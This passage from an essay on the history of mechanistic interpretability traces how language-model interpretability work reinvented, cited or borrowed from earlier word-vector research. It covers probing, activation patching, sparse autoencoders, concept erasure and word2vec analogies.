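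Mechanistic interpretability began with images rather than language. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers started in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, then the main approach in image research, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Explaining an image network through its internal parts was a departure from that approach. Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, when others had already been studying the internal parts of those models for about five years.

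Many newcomers joined from outside language research, often because they hoped understanding language models would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because the findings might speed up dangerous AI development. Many language researchers therefore did not know that this community was growing, and many of its members did not know the older literature. Popular guides for newcomers often started the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

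Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to one community or the other by its lead authors' background, not its methods. They consider the methods largely the same, so their history is mainly about who read whose work.

### Complaints about reinvention

The friction became public in 2023, as mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Shauli Ravfogel, who had led the work on removing gender from GloVe vectors by repeatedly training classifiers, objected that one supposedly new result had already been published.

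Yoav Artzi's complaint was directly about word vectors. One finding reminded Artzi of an example about Florida in a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg. Artzi granted that current language models probably do the same thing much better, but thought the ability was not new.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model to another. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

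The complaints show that some authors overlooked earlier work, but not how often. Most are social media posts by members of the older community, to which Saphra's early research also belongs. Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the newer community with original discoveries, such as the induction head. This is an attention head that works with another to continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after ABABA. Earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time.

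Like mechanistic interpretability researchers, embedding researchers seem to have neglected their predecessors' work, judging by the citation counts for word2vec and the earlier work it drew on.

### Citations and borrowed methods

Anthropic's studies of sparse autoencoders acknowledge the research on word vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe their work as part of a longer tradition that included early studies of word embeddings. Templeton and colleagues give a similar history in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Both papers cite the main attempts to split word vectors into readable parts. Bricken and colleagues also cite Word2Sense, in which Panigrahi and colleagues (2019) represented each word as a mixture of a few senses.

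| Work on word vectors | What Bricken and colleagues cite it for | What Templeton and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues | directions that people can interpret | the linear representation hypothesis |
| Arora and colleagues | sparse coding of word vectors | an early form of superposition, and dictionary learning on embeddings |
| Faruqui and colleagues | sparse coding of word vectors | dictionary learning on embeddings |
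| Subramanian and colleagues | a sparse autoencoder for word vectors | dictionary learning on embeddings |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | dictionary learning on word vectors | dictionary learning on embeddings |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | a topic model applied to word vectors | not cited |

Templeton and colleagues add that many of the older papers anticipated current thinking about superposition, though often in different terms. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for directions related to bias. Bricken and colleagues follow their mention of the 2013 vector arithmetic with "but see" and another reference, so they apparently knew the result needed qualifying.

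These citations do not establish where the method came from. Bricken and colleagues first tried several standard algorithms for dictionary learning. They chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it could handle 8 billion activations. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. They particularly credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues, whose interim reports after *Toy Models of Superposition* focused on sparse autoencoders. SPINE had used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors five years before those reports, but Anthropic's version lacks SPINE's distinctive parts, such as the upper limit on activations and the penalty for partly active units. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to SPINE, but there is no clear sign that they borrowed from it.

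Bricken and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, a check similar to the one that had cast doubt on probing results. The random transformer's features had a higher median automatic score than the trained transformer's, mainly because many of them were active on just one token and were therefore easy to describe. Human ratings were higher for the trained transformer. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 appendix therefore already contained the warning that Heap and colleagues developed in 2025. Random controls are common in machine learning, so they may have thought of this one without drawing on the probing literature.

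Other researchers took more from work on word vectors. Jha and colleagues adapted a method developed for matching languages. Park, Choe and Veitch tested their theory mostly on word pairs from an analogy test. Turner and colleagues named word analogies as a forerunner of steering. Ilharco and colleagues used the example of kings and queens without citing a source, which suggests that by 2022 it was familiar enough not to need one.

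The paper on analogies by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also appears in a 2026 bibliography on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. This is much weaker evidence than any of the evidence above, because a listing alone suggests that people still know the paper, but not that they use anything from it.

### A shared source in neuroscience

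The sparse coding of word vectors and the sparse coding of activations may look alike because both descend from research on vision. Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who asked in a 1997 paper whether the visual cortex uses a sparse code. In that research, biological neurons represented the parts that add up to an image, with only a few active at a time. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of artificial neurons as the data and look for the sparse parts that add up to it.

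Two groups could thus have taken nearly the same equation from neuroscience or from a textbook. But the two lines of research are also connected through Yubei Chen and Olshausen, one of the originators of sparse coding. Both men co-authored the 2019 study that named word factors by hand and the 2021 study that applied sparse coding to BERT. These studies are the most direct route by which sparse coding passed from word vectors to transformers, and Templeton and colleagues cite both.

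Templeton and colleagues trace steering to vector arithmetic in networks that generate images, including work on faces by Radford, Metz and Chintala, who had cited the *king* and *queen* example from word vectors. A researcher who learned about steering from image models could therefore have picked up the idea from word vectors without reading about them.

### People who worked on both

Concept erasure is a clearer case of work on word vectors continuing in language models. Ravfogel removed gender from GloVe vectors in 2020, then developed LEACE with Nora Belrose and others, who used it to erase information from language models. In 2024, Belrose announced that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, was publishing sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B. Templeton and colleagues cite LEACE as a way to suppress a concept.

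The 2020 paper on word equations is by Adly Templeton, and the 2024 Anthropic study has a first author of the same name, which suggests another such link. They are probably the same person, though neither paper confirms it. Both studies use sparse coding, and the 2020 paper closes with the hope of learning how such methods apply to deep networks. According to *Adly Templeton*, an author page in the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the earlier paper appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2021, so it belonged to the older community. The 2024 study does not cite it, so a reader following the references would not find the connection.

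### The version of word2vec that people remembered

Leading mechanistic interpretability researchers knew about word vectors. Olah wrote an essay on them in 2014, six years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared. Nanda later wrote an exercise about them, *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, in which readers look for similar structure in the table of token vectors at the start of a language model. It introduces word2vec as a famous result from "old school language models".

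Nanda took the idea of testing countries and capitals from Merullo and colleagues, averaged the offsets of some pairs, and tested the average on other pairs. The average offset accounted for 18.58% of the other pairs' variance, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. The exercise describes this as weaker than real word2vec, where the figure "should be closer to 100%".

Measurements of word2vec suggest otherwise. Suppose every offset has length 1 and consists of a shared direction plus noise that is unrelated between pairs. If the shared direction accounts for a fraction *s* of each offset's squared length, then the average cosine between two offsets is also *s*. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found an average cosine of 0.198 for encyclopaedic relations in word2vec, a group that includes countries and capitals. By this estimate, the shared direction would account for about 20% of the variance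 in word2vec, almost the same as in Nanda's language model. The comparison is rough because the words differ and the group contains nine other relations, but the word2vec estimate is still far below 100%.

A random vector is also an easy baseline to beat. A shuffled list of capitals, which Fournier and colleagues used, would have been harder. The exercise thus repeated the appealing 2013 claim that *man* minus *woman* equals *king* minus *queen*, but left out the later studies that had qualified it.

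It was quicker to test whether a model used the directions it contained. Nanda had found that a single direction in the token vectors recorded how many characters each token has. A commenter suspected that Pythia-70M, a small language model, used this direction to keep lines of text about equally long. Removing or adding the direction had almost no effect on where the model ended its lines. A reply reported that in another model, changing the direction had a large effect on ending lines after 80 characters.
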